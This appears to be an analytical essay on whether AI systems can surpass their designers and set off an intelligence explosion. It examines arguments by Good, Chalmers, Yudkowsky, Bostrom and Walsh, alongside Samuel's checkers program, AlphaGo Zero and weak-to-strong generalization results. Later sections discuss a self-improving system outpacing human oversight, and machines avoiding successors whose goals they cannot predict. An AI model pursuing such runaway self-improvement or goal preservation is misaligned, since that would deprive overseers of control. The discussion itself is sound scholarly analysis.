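A combination lock shows the difference. A good lock opens only when every wheel is right, and gives no sign when only some of them are. On a badly made lock, each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, so a thief can set the wheels one at a time. Both locks have the same number of combinations, but the badly made one is easier to open because the thief can detect partial success.

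Ashby also gave a lower limit on the number of trials. The most informative yes-or-no test eliminates half of the remaining candidates, so a search using such tests needs only log₂ N trials, or about 6,644 for the 1,000 components. Few real problems come with tests that good, but the gap between 6,644 and 10²⁰⁰⁰ means that the number of candidates alone is a very poor guide to whether a search is practical.

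Real problems mostly fall between the two locks. Ashby hoped that social and economic systems would often break up into parts that could be adjusted more or less separately, though he offered little evidence. He also pointed out that when a small change in a design makes only a small change in how well it works, a search can follow the direction of improvement without trying every possibility. He observed that aircraft design is fairly direct where performance varies smoothly, but laborious near the critical speeds where it doesn't. Chess is hard for the same reason, since moving a rook by one square can turn a win into a loss.

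Training neural networks depends heavily on continuity. We can calculate whether to raise or lower each weight only because the error changes smoothly as the weights change. One pass through the calculation gives a direction for every weight, even if there are billions, whereas trying combinations of weights would be hopeless.

So Ashby's argument implies that a problem is within reach if somebody can state a test for success that also rewards partial success. It is much weaker for problems where success is all or nothing, and it doesn't help where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

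### What evolution shows

Ashby noted that natural selection has the same form as his machine. Mutation supplies the candidates and survival selects among them, without a designer. Chalmers turns this into an argument for human-level AI. Evolution produced human intelligence despite having no intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should be able to produce something similar, and much faster.

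One can accept that evolution produced human minds and still deny that engineers could repeat it, since evolution may have needed an enormously complex history or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers discusses a version of the luck objection that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised in response to his original paper. Whether intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a thousand or one in a billion billion, everyone who asks how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did. The fact that it evolved here is therefore poor evidence about how easily it evolves. This is an observer-selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

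There are two replies, and Chalmers has some sympathy with both. One relies on the self-indication assumption, the principle that a person reasoning from their own existence should, other things being equal, favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. There are more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so the principle supports that hypothesis. But the principle is controversial, and this reply won't persuade anyone who rejects it.

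The other reply is to look at intelligence that evolved separately on Earth. Octopuses are capable animals whose ancestors split from ours long before either line had much of a brain. We would be here to ask the question even if octopuses had not become clever, so the selection effect doesn't cancel this evidence in the same way. But octopuses are far less intelligent than humans, and the hard step might come after their level of intelligence. Chalmers makes the evolutionary argument secondary to the argument that engineers could copy a brain.

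The worry about luck affects only the use of the argument to estimate how hard it would be for engineers to produce intelligence. It doesn't weaken the case against the causal principle, because one success is enough to refute it, however lucky that success was.

### Methods that can be extended

Chalmers tries to explain how AI could go from reaching the human level to passing it with the idea of an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces a human-level AI, a somewhat better version should soon produce an AI above that level.

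His examples show that the condition rules out some methods. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more accurately doesn't produce a more intelligent brain either. Learning and artificial evolution are better candidates, because engineers can improve the learning procedure, run it for longer or give it more to learn from.

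The computer scientist Drew McDermott objects that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replies that this step requires only a method that can be extended a little beyond the human level. He relies on a different argument for what happens after that.

An opponent could still say that human intelligence happens to be at the limit of what any method can reach, or that there is no easy way to go beyond it. Chalmers finds neither very plausible in advance, and it would be an odd coincidence if the limit for all machines lay exactly at the human level. However, he defines an "extendible" method as one that can easily be improved, so showing that any actual method qualifies takes evidence from systems that people have built.

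### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, provided some of the earliest evidence. He spent years of his spare time writing programs that learned to play checkers, and demonstrated one on television in 1956. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reports that in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, a computer can learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program.

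The program couldn't work out checkers completely. Samuel estimated that exploring every path through the game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. So it looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of numerical features of the board. It then chose its move by assuming that the opponent would always make the reply that was worst for the program.

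Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. He didn't supply their weights, and for most features he didn't know whether having more was good or bad. The program learned the weights by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. During a game, Alpha adjusted its weights while Beta's stayed fixed. After each of its moves, Alpha compared its earlier score for the position with a new score based on looking ahead from the current position. If the new score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so the program increased the weights of the features that had counted in Alpha's favour and reduced the others. It regularly replaced the least useful feature with one from the reserve list. When Alpha won, Beta took over its weights.

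A program can turn the small advantage it gets from looking ahead into a larger one. A score based on looking ahead is usually a little more reliable than a score based on the current position alone, because looking ahead resolves some of the uncertainty. Training the program to predict the look-ahead score from the current position alone improves both scores, because the program also uses these predictions to score the positions where each look-ahead ends.

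In the first series of 28 games, Alpha began with equal weights on 16 arbitrary features and at first played extremely poorly. By the end, people described the program as a better-than-average player. The learning was erratic, so Samuel made several changes. In the first 28 games of the next series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. After 28 games, the program still hadn't learned how to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

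These are games between two copies of the program, and the paper records no match against Samuel. The claim that the program beat its programmer rests on his own report, though he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his defeats. Beating him was also a modest achievement. Samuel's later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, describes a much improved program that still couldn't outplay the masters.

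The experiment meets Ashby's requirement that a machine should win by better judgment and not only by calculating more. The program played badly at the start of training and fairly well at the end, using the same basic method of looking ahead. The main change was in how it judged positions. So the program surpassed its designer at one task, partly through judgment that the designer didn't have.

### What Samuel and Wiener disagreed about

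In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He held that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them dangerous as well as effective. He gave checkers programs as an example. He admitted that their list of features was rigid, but said that people who had played them found originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy.

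Wiener also worried about speed. He allowed that people may always be able to understand a machine's behaviour eventually. But if a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may understand what it did only after the damage is done.

Samuel replied in *Science* four months later and defended the belief that Wiener had rejected. In the part of his reply quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that was not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Its apparent intentions, he argued, are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. Some twenty years later, in his comments on *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he still complained about Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

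Samuel took this side although his own program had beaten him, but the two men were mostly talking about different things. Samuel was talking about goals, and there his program is evidence for his view, because it could never have discovered by itself which game he wanted it to play. The one feature whose direction he fixed by hand was the advantage in pieces. He pointed out that if he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play better and better give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

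Wiener was right about skill. Samuel gave his program the rules, a goal, a list of features and a procedure for adjusting weights. He didn't put in the weights themselves, because he didn't know them, and they made the difference between bad play and good play. The claim that he put them in indirectly, by writing the procedure that found them, relies on the weak reading of Lovelace's remark, which is true of every program.

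Samuel's checkers program chose from a list of features of the game that a person had supplied, and Samuel wrote that he had found no satisfactory way for it to generate its own. So perhaps machines could only rearrange what people already knew about a subject.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, removed most of that doubt in 2017. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, describes how it worked. The program started with the rules, the positions of the stones and a neural network with random weights, but no human games and no list of features.

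The network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. To choose a move, the program uses these to guide a search through possible continuations, with 1,600 simulations per move during training. The search usually finds better moves than the network would have suggested alone. The program plays a whole game against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the moves the search selected, and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network guides the next searches, and the cycle repeats. This is recognisably Samuel's method, with a network in place of the list of features.

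After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. That earlier version had learned partly from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's best professionals online.

The new program also had a better network design, so the 100–0 result doesn't by itself show that human games were holding the machine back. Silver and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training the same kind of network on expert human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

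They also measured how much of the program's strength came from search. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning roughly ten games for each one lost, the full program scored 5,185. The network playing its first choice without search scored 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. Search added a great deal, but the network alone already played at a professional level, and none of that skill came from the designers' understanding of Go.

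AlphaGo Zero is a clear case of a machine surpassing its designers at one task. The conditions were about as favourable as possible, because the rules of Go are completely known, a computer can easily play millions of games, and the winner is never in dispute. The program is also far from a general intelligence, since it can't explain a move or decide to study something else.

### Students that surpass their teachers

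A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, which has no final score. A system that learns by imitation is sometimes better than those it imitates, because imitation can filter out mistakes.

The simplest case is a vote. Suppose that three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

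0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single judge. With five judges the figure is about 83.7%. However, both conditions matter. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many judges there are. And if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, less often than one judge.

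Edwin Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained networks similar to language models to predict the next move in records of online games, using only games by players below a certain rating. They then varied the "temperature", which controls how often a model picks a move other than the one it rates most probable. At a temperature close to zero, it almost always picks the most probable move.

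At low temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a level of roughly 1,500. To see how this can happen, suppose that 40% of weak players find the good move in a position and the rest spread their choices over many different blunders. Most of them blunder, but the good move is still the most common choice. A model at low temperature picks the most common choice nearly every time, which amounts to holding a vote among the players in its training data.

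The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed 1,500. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data, which fits how voting works. Better players make fewer scattered errors for a vote to correct, and a vote can't correct errors that most of them share or find a strong move that hardly any of them would play. The models that surpassed all their teachers did so at one task, and only by combining what the teachers already knew between them, so a chain of designers couldn't get far on this effect alone.

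Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know what happens when people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small, weak model in place of the people. They trained this model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones.

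The measure of success was how much of the gap between the two models the large one recovered when trained on the small one's labels. If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. On a set of standard language tasks, a model from the GPT-4 family trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half. Adding a training term that favored the large model's own confident answers over the small model's labels raised the figure to nearly 80%. But when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the large models usually recovered only about a tenth.

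Why would a student do better than the labels it learns from? Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur gave one explanation in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). Let f be the correct function, w the weak teacher's version of it, and s the function that the student learns. Suppose that the set of functions the student can learn contains f, and that it is convex, meaning that a blend of any two functions in the set is also in the set. If s is the function in the set that is closest to w, then

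‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖w − f‖² − ‖s − w‖²,

where the double bars measure the distance between two functions. The student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. Roughly speaking, the student can't reproduce errors that don't fit any rule it is able to learn, so it leaves them out. The assumption that the correct function is among those the student can learn does much of the work here.

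For a large language model, that assumption is plausible because of its earlier training. GPT-4 had already been trained on a vast amount of text by people who knew far more than GPT-2 did, so the weak labels mostly determined which of its existing abilities it used. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this as a weakness in the comparison, because a future system that surpasses people won't have been trained on examples of superhuman work. In 2025, Marko Medvedev and colleagues proved that the effect can occur without any earlier training, in very simple networks where the student's only advantage is its greater size. They also proved that there are limits to how far the student can outperform its teacher.

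These experiments show that weak supervision doesn't limit a capable system to its supervisor's level. They aren't evidence that a designer can create new ability, because in the main experiments OpenAI's engineers had already built the stronger model by other means.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Beating a designer at Go does not show whether machines can discover things outside games that no person knows. Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a computer can often check an answer that nobody could have predicted.

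Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, closely follows Ashby's design. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores the result, and the system keeps the best programs as starting points for more changes. The language model replaces Ashby's random source. It proposes sensible changes far more often than noise would, so the search needs far fewer trials.

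AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications, in a form that still works when the entries are themselves matrices. Since 1969, the best general method of this kind for complex numbers had needed 49. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known result in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth. Most of these problems involved finding the largest or smallest example of something, so the search could score every candidate and detect partial success.

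A proof is harder to search for, since an argument that is nearly right may prove nothing. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which have become a popular test for AI. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, pointed out that the model had located solutions others had already published.

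A better case came in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 produced an argument for Erdős problem 728, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned the argument into a proof that a computer could check line by line. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt, and that nobody seemed to have published the result before.

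The engineers who built these systems didn't have the proof, so the machines did more than return what their designers had put in. But Tao has also cautioned that many of Erdős's problems had received little attention, and that AI's early successes came largely from the easier ones. A specialist might have solved problem 728 in a few weeks if one had tried. To that extent, the result is evidence that machines can work through neglected problems faster and more cheaply than people can, but weaker evidence that they have better mathematical judgment than the best mathematicians. AlphaGo Zero is much stronger evidence of superior judgment, but only in Go.

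## The view that each generation can build a better one

AlphaGo Zero plays Go far better than its designers do, but it can't help them design its replacement. For each generation to build a better one, successors must also be better at building successors. I. J. Good thought that one sufficiently able machine would start such a chain, though his paragraph leaves out several premises. Chalmers supplied them, and the argument depends most on one of them, the proportionality thesis.

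### The inference behind Good's argument

Let x₀ be the capability of the people who build the first machine, and x₁ the capability of that machine. As before, D(x) is the capability of the best system that a designer with capability x could produce. The inference then runs as follows:

1. The machine is more capable than the people who built it, so x₁ > x₀.
2. A more capable designer has a higher design capacity, so D(x₁) > D(x₀).
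3. People built the machine, so it is no better than the best they could have built, and D(x₀) ≥ x₁.
4. Therefore D(x₁) > x₁, which means that the machine could build something better than itself.

If the machine was the best its makers could build, then anything it can build that they couldn't is better than the machine itself. If they could have built a better one, it is even easier to conclude that the machine can build something better than itself. The same argument applies to the next machine, with the first machine as its maker, and to each machine after that.

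The logic is sound, so an opponent has to reject a premise. Step 2 is the most vulnerable, because it assumes that a more capable designer can build better things and not merely build the same things faster. An optimizing compiler, which translates programs into machine code and makes them run faster, illustrates the difference. Run on its own source code, it can produce a faster copy of itself. But the copy performs the same optimizations as the original, so repeating the process gains nothing. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, mentions this as a case where self-improvement goes nowhere. (Eliezer Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.)

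Step 2 also assumes that a more capable machine is possible. If x₁ were the highest capability any machine could have, D(x₁) would equal x₁, however good the machine was at design.

If an AI system is of any use to the laboratory that made it, the two together are a better designer than the laboratory was alone. This satisfies step 1, which may look hard to do when the maker is a whole laboratory, as it is today. By step 2, the two can then build something better than the laboratory's previous best.

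Even if every premise holds, the gains can shrink with each generation. In the earlier chain, which starts at 100 and never reaches 160, D(x) = 80 + x/2. A more capable designer therefore has a higher design capacity, and every machine in the chain can build a better one, as Good argued. An explosion needs a further premise about how much better each generation is than the last.

### Chalmers's formal version

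Chalmers's further premise is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. To make this precise, Chalmers uses a number G that measures some capacity of a system. G′(a) is then the highest value of G that system a could give to a system it creates. (The mark in G′ has nothing to do with derivatives.) He assumes that people can take the first step:

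G′(people) > G(people).

He also assumes that if a and b are any two systems in the chain, and a has more G than b, then

G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

Chalmers calls this condition strict tracking. A system with twice as much G as another must have at least twice as much design capacity.

Now let A₀ be people and A₁ a machine that they can build with more G than they have. Let δ = G(A₁)/G(A₀), which is greater than 1. Strict tracking gives

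G′(A₁) ≥ δ × G′(A₀) ≥ δ × G(A₁).

The second inequality holds because people can build A₁, so their design capacity is at least G(A₁). A₁ can therefore build a machine A₂ with at least δ times its own G. Repeating the argument shows that G grows by a factor of at least δ in every generation, so G(Aₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(A₀).

If each generation is δ times as good as the last, a 100-fold increase takes log 100 / log δ generations, rounded up. That is 7 generations if each is twice as good as the last, and 49 if each is 10% better (δ = 1.1). Even a 1% gain is enough, although it takes 463 generations.

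Put more simply, strict tracking requires that the ratio of G′ to G never fall along the chain. If people can build something 30% more capable than themselves, every successor must be able to build something at least 30% more capable than itself. In the chain that never reaches 160, the ratio starts at 1.3, then falls to about 1.12 and 1.05, so the condition fails at the second step.

McDermott objected that if each increase is exponentially smaller than the one before, the series will approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because a system counts as the next in the series only if it exceeds its maker by a fixed minimum. This reply answers the formal objection but leaves open whether each system can build a successor that meets the definition. Chalmers accepted this. He called the proportionality thesis the key issue and said he was mildly disappointed that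 none of the 26 papers written in response to his article focused on it.

### What the argument can do without

Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis to hold only for one type of system that people can build, for one value of δ, and for a limited number of generations. He does not need it to hold for all possible minds and all the way to infinity, which would be hard to believe. If each generation gains 10%, G grows more than 100-fold in 49 generations, even if progress then stops for good. Muehlhauser (2012) likewise holds that an intelligence explosion requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people.

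The chain also doesn't have to start with a machine as capable as Good's ultraintelligent one. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection can't write a paper on computer science, yet it produced human beings. He thinks a machine as good at computer science as John von Neumann, working faster and on more things at once than any person could, would be enough to start an explosion if one is possible. It could still be bad at other things, such as persuading people. In 2013 he guessed that the threshold lay well below such a machine but well above an improved compiler.

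The argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single capacity. G might be programming ability, and the capacity that people care about, which Chalmers calls H, might be some kind of reasoning. H can grow more slowly than G, as long as it reaches any given level once G is high enough. Chalmers calls this loose tracking. If a 100-fold increase in H took a 1,000-fold increase in G, a chain that gained 10% in G each generation would need 73 generations to achieve it, instead of the 49 needed if H kept pace with G.

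But some capacities might not increase with G at all. Programming ability could grow rapidly without any improvement in the ability to make peace or be happy. Chalmers answers that G need only correlate with the ability to build systems that have the capacity in question, so a brilliant programmer who isn't happy might still be able to design a happy machine.

This flexibility is limited because G must still be enough to improve the next designer, and designing AI takes more than programming. A machine twice as good at programming but no better at choosing experiments might build a successor only slightly better than itself. Chalmers allows several capacities to amplify one another, but then all the necessary ones have to improve.

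### The choice of scale

Whether gains are proportionate depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose each version of a chess program gains 100 Elo points over the last, starting from 2,000. The percentage gains in Elo shrink, from 5% to about 4.8% and then 4.5%. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning, so each version's odds of beating a fixed opponent are about 1.78 times those of the version before. For the same programs, strict tracking fails on the Elo scale but can hold on the scale of odds.

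Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. An argument that fails on one measure can also work on another. In the chain that never reaches 160, the remaining distance halves with each generation, from 60 to 30 to 15. If we define G as 1 divided by that distance, G doubles in every generation and the chain satisfies both of Chalmers's conditions. After seven generations, G is 128 times its original value, but the latest machine's capability is only about 159.5 on the original scale.

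Chalmers therefore requires a scale that fits our intuitive sense of intelligence, and on which the final increase leads to something we could reasonably call superintelligence. This excludes tricks like the last one, but intuition gives little guidance about what "twice as intelligent as Einstein" would mean. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group discussion, asked how to compare two computers of different power. The more powerful one might be twice as smart because it calculates twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by a fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead.

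A serious weakness in the general argument is that it doesn't specify units for intelligence. Without them, the claim that 10% more intelligence yields 10% better successors has no definite meaning. Measuring something with natural units, such as how much research a system completes in a month, avoids part of the problem, but the thesis then becomes a claim about research output and needs its own evidence.

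### The evidence for proportionality

Chalmers supports his thesis mainly by comparing people. He considers the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer, while the average person could design "nothing of importance". If small differences in ability have such large effects, a 10% increase might lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase much larger than 10%.

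The comparison suggests that a little more ability can matter a great deal. But Turing's computers couldn't design anything, so the comparison doesn't show that better designers produce better designers. It may also reflect a threshold, where someone just able to solve a problem gets a result that someone slightly less able can't. That wouldn't tell us what a person as far above Turing as he was above the average would achieve. Turing also had training, colleagues and earlier discoveries to draw on, which most people of his time didn't.

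When Chalmers gave a talk in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience parodied Good's argument. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that we know how to teach a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10% better than another produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The limits of the human brain might also make the gains diminish.

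The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so anyone who rejects one and accepts the other has to point to a relevant difference. The best candidate is that a teacher can't enlarge a pupil's brain, while the designer of an AI system can give its successor more hardware, a different structure and a better way of learning. That removes the limit that makes a teaching explosion implausible, although other limits may take its place.

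### Getting stuck on a low hill

A chain might also fail because no series of small improvements leads to the better designs. A hiker in fog who always walks uphill will reach the top of a hill, but possibly a low one, with a valley between him and the mountains. A line of AI systems might similarly reach a local maximum, a design that any small change would make worse.

Chalmers thinks designers are unlikely to get stuck at a local maximum because minds can vary in so many ways. A design is a local maximum only if every available small change would make it worse. If there were 100 independent changes, each with an even chance of improving the design, the chance of all of them making it worse would be about 1 in 10³⁰. Real design choices aren't independent, and a designer still has to find an improvement, so the calculation only illustrates why having more ways to vary a design helps.

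Chalmers adds that designers can leap to a different kind of system as well as climb by improving the one they have. Samuel's checkers program could have adjusted the weights on its 38 features forever without becoming anything like AlphaGo Zero. People got from one to the other by abandoning lists of features and building a different kind of system. To leap on purpose, a designer needs some reason to expect that an untried design will work. Since people have managed this, a more capable designer should manage it too, at least sometimes. Chalmers allows that climbing and leaping may never reach some kinds of mind, and he concludes only that they can go far beyond ordinary human abilities.

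### How speed changes the timetable

The argument so far does not determine how long a generation takes. A chain of 49 generations would take almost a century at two years each. Advocates of a rapid explosion therefore often add the argument for a speed explosion. In this argument, each generation takes two years of the designer's own time and doubles the speed of the next designer, so infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years.

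If each machine were also 10% more intelligent than its maker, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within those four years. But physical limits would stop the process long before the 49th generation, which would have only about a fifth of a microsecond to do its work. Light travels less than 70 metres in that time.

A limit on speed changes the timetable less than one might expect. Yudkowsky argues that thinking at least a million times faster than a human brain should be physically possible. Reaching that speed would take about 20 doublings, or just under four years. If speed then stopped increasing, two years of thought would take about a minute, so another 29 generations would take about half an hour. The whole 100-fold gain would still take only about four years.

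Work that faster thinking can't speed up does lengthen the timetable. If each generation also needed a month to manufacture chips or run physical experiments, the 49 generations would take about eight years instead of four. If each needed an extra year, they would take about 53. The speed argument therefore depends heavily on how long the slowest necessary step takes, and its two-year figure is only an illustration.

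Yudkowsky doesn't take his own version of the calculation literally either, but he thinks it exposes a mistake in simple forecasts. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why one of Kurzweil's graphs showed computers improving at the historical rate even after a $1,000 machine had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would be what kept the trend going. Yudkowsky objects that engineers cause the trend, so engineers who think much faster should make it steeper. His objection is a good reason not to assume the old rate would continue, but it doesn't establish what the new rate would be.

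### Whether anyone would want to continue

Chalmers thinks motivation is the most likely obstacle. People may lose interest in building more capable machines, or ban them. Machines more capable than people may not want to build successors either, perhaps because their designers made them that way, or because they realise that successors wouldn't be in their interests.

One might reply that the process needs only one machine that greatly values creating better ones. Chalmers thinks this may be right if that machine is the first to exceed human intelligence. If it comes later, others may be able to stop it. He once asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether their government might try to prevent such research. They agreed that it wouldn't, because a ban would make a foreign power more likely to build such machines first.

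Yudkowsky sets motivation aside, partly because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to become more capable. More intelligence helps whether the aim is to fill space with happy civilisations or with giant cheesecakes. But a more capable successor serves its maker's goal only if it shares that goal, and Yudkowsky expects rational agents to avoid changes to their own code that would alter their goals. A machine that couldn't predict its successor's goals might therefore have a strong reason not to build one, even though it could.

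### Reinvesting the gains

Yudkowsky treats the intelligence explosion as a problem about returns on investment, asking how large the next gain in ability will be if AI systems use the last one to improve AI. He illustrates this with a nuclear reactor, although he denies that AI must behave like one. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split more atoms and release more neutrons. Let k be the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces this way. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

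For a chain of designers, we can think of k as each gain divided by the one before. When the gains halve each time, k is 0.5. When every machine is 1.1 times as capable as its maker, each gain is 1.1 times the previous gain, so k is 1.1. Chalmers's strict tracking therefore keeps k above 1.

Yudkowsky describes three possible worlds. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1. Engineers can build a machine as able as von Neumann, but millions of these machines achieve little more than one, and people remain cheaper to employ. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI gradually does more of the world's intellectual work and the economy grows faster, perhaps doubling in a month to a year, as the economist Robin Hanson predicted. In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and the gains come quickly, so a single system might become far more capable than the rest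 of the world.

The reactor also shows why the delay between gains matters. In the first self-sustaining artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without them k would have been just below 1, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

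Some of an AI system's gains could also arrive sooner than others. Better software might be usable at once, while a new chip factory takes years. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving system to prefer quick gains, even small ones. A gain of 0.1% an hour, if it could continue, would compound to more than 6,000-fold in a year, compared with 100-fold from a hypothetical single improvement that took the whole year.

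His main reason for expecting a high k is human evolution. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he sees no sign that each improvement in intelligence was much harder to find than the last. Natural selection made these improvements, without *Homo erectus* using its intelligence to redesign its own brain. If *Homo erectus* had been able to do that, each improvement would have made the next one come sooner. People have since invented farming, science and computers, but haven't been able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

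The argument explains why human history may be a poor guide to machines that can redesign themselves, but it is much weaker as evidence about the size of the gains. The problem of units applies here too, because nobody has a scale for comparing the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* with the step from *Homo erectus* to us. Yudkowsky calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and grants that selection for intelligence was probably increasing and that what is hard for evolution may not be hard for engineers.

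He also infers that a machine trying to improve itself without outside help will usually either get stuck or take off, with only a narrow range in between. The steady progress of recent AI doesn't refute this, because people still supply part of the effort. But it does show that machines can contribute substantially to their successors for a long time without taking off on their own.

### Effort divided by difficulty

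In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separated the effort that goes into improving a system from the difficulty of improving it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes.

Under this ratio, the same chain could grow in very different ways. If people supply a constant effort and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence rises at a constant rate. Once the system itself supplies most of the effort, optimization power may rise in proportion to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort and difficulty cancel out, and growth is linear again. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence,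 intelligence in the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, as in the speed argument.

According to the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expected optimization power to increase because human-level AI would attract more interest and investment, and because at a "crossover" point much of the effort would come from the AI itself. He also thought recalcitrance was likely to fall. For example, a system that had just reached the human level might improve rapidly by reading the internet or moving to more hardware.

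In the comments, one reader asked why a system that reads at superhuman speed wouldn't have read most of the internet on its way to the human level. The objection was a good one, because developers train language models on vast amounts of online text, using a great deal of hardware, so much of this easy improvement has come before the point where Bostrom's argument depends on it. Another reader noted that such gains happen only once anyway. That reader also thought it was a big leap from saying that a project will attract more effort to saying that it will grow large enough to drive most of its own improvement.

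It is also uncertain in general whether recalcitrance rises or falls. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* considers the experience curve, the tendency of costs to fall as an industry's total production rises. This looks like falling recalcitrance, but some of the savings come from technical progress elsewhere in the economy. And in many attempts to optimize a system, returns diminish as total effort grows.

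Bostrom's ratio doesn't settle whether a chain will accelerate, but it shows why growing effort isn't evidence that it will. More money, more hardware and more capable machines all increase effort, the numerator. If improvements become harder to find as fast as effort grows, progress will be no quicker than before.

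## The view that the gains shrink from one generation to the next

Rising difficulty can do more than slow a chain down. Suppose a designer with a capability of 100 builds a machine that is 10% more capable, that machine builds one 5% more capable than itself, and the percentage keeps halving. Capability rises to 110, then 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9. The gains never stop, but capability levels off at about 1.21 times the starting level:

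1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh gives a similar example. If each generation improves by only half the last change, he writes, the system will never do more than double its intelligence. This assumes that the first gain is at most half the starting level. He thought most AI systems up to then had followed this pattern, with easy gains early on and great difficulty afterwards. Roman Yampolskiy wrote a reply to Walsh, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), but he too says that improvements are likely to become rarer and smaller once the easy ones have been made.

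However, capability can grow without limit even if the gains keep shrinking. If the nth gain is 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), capability eventually passes any given level, though it takes about 620 generations to double and about 6 × 10¹⁹ to grow 100-fold. So a critic who wants to show that a chain levels off has to show that the gains shrink fast enough.

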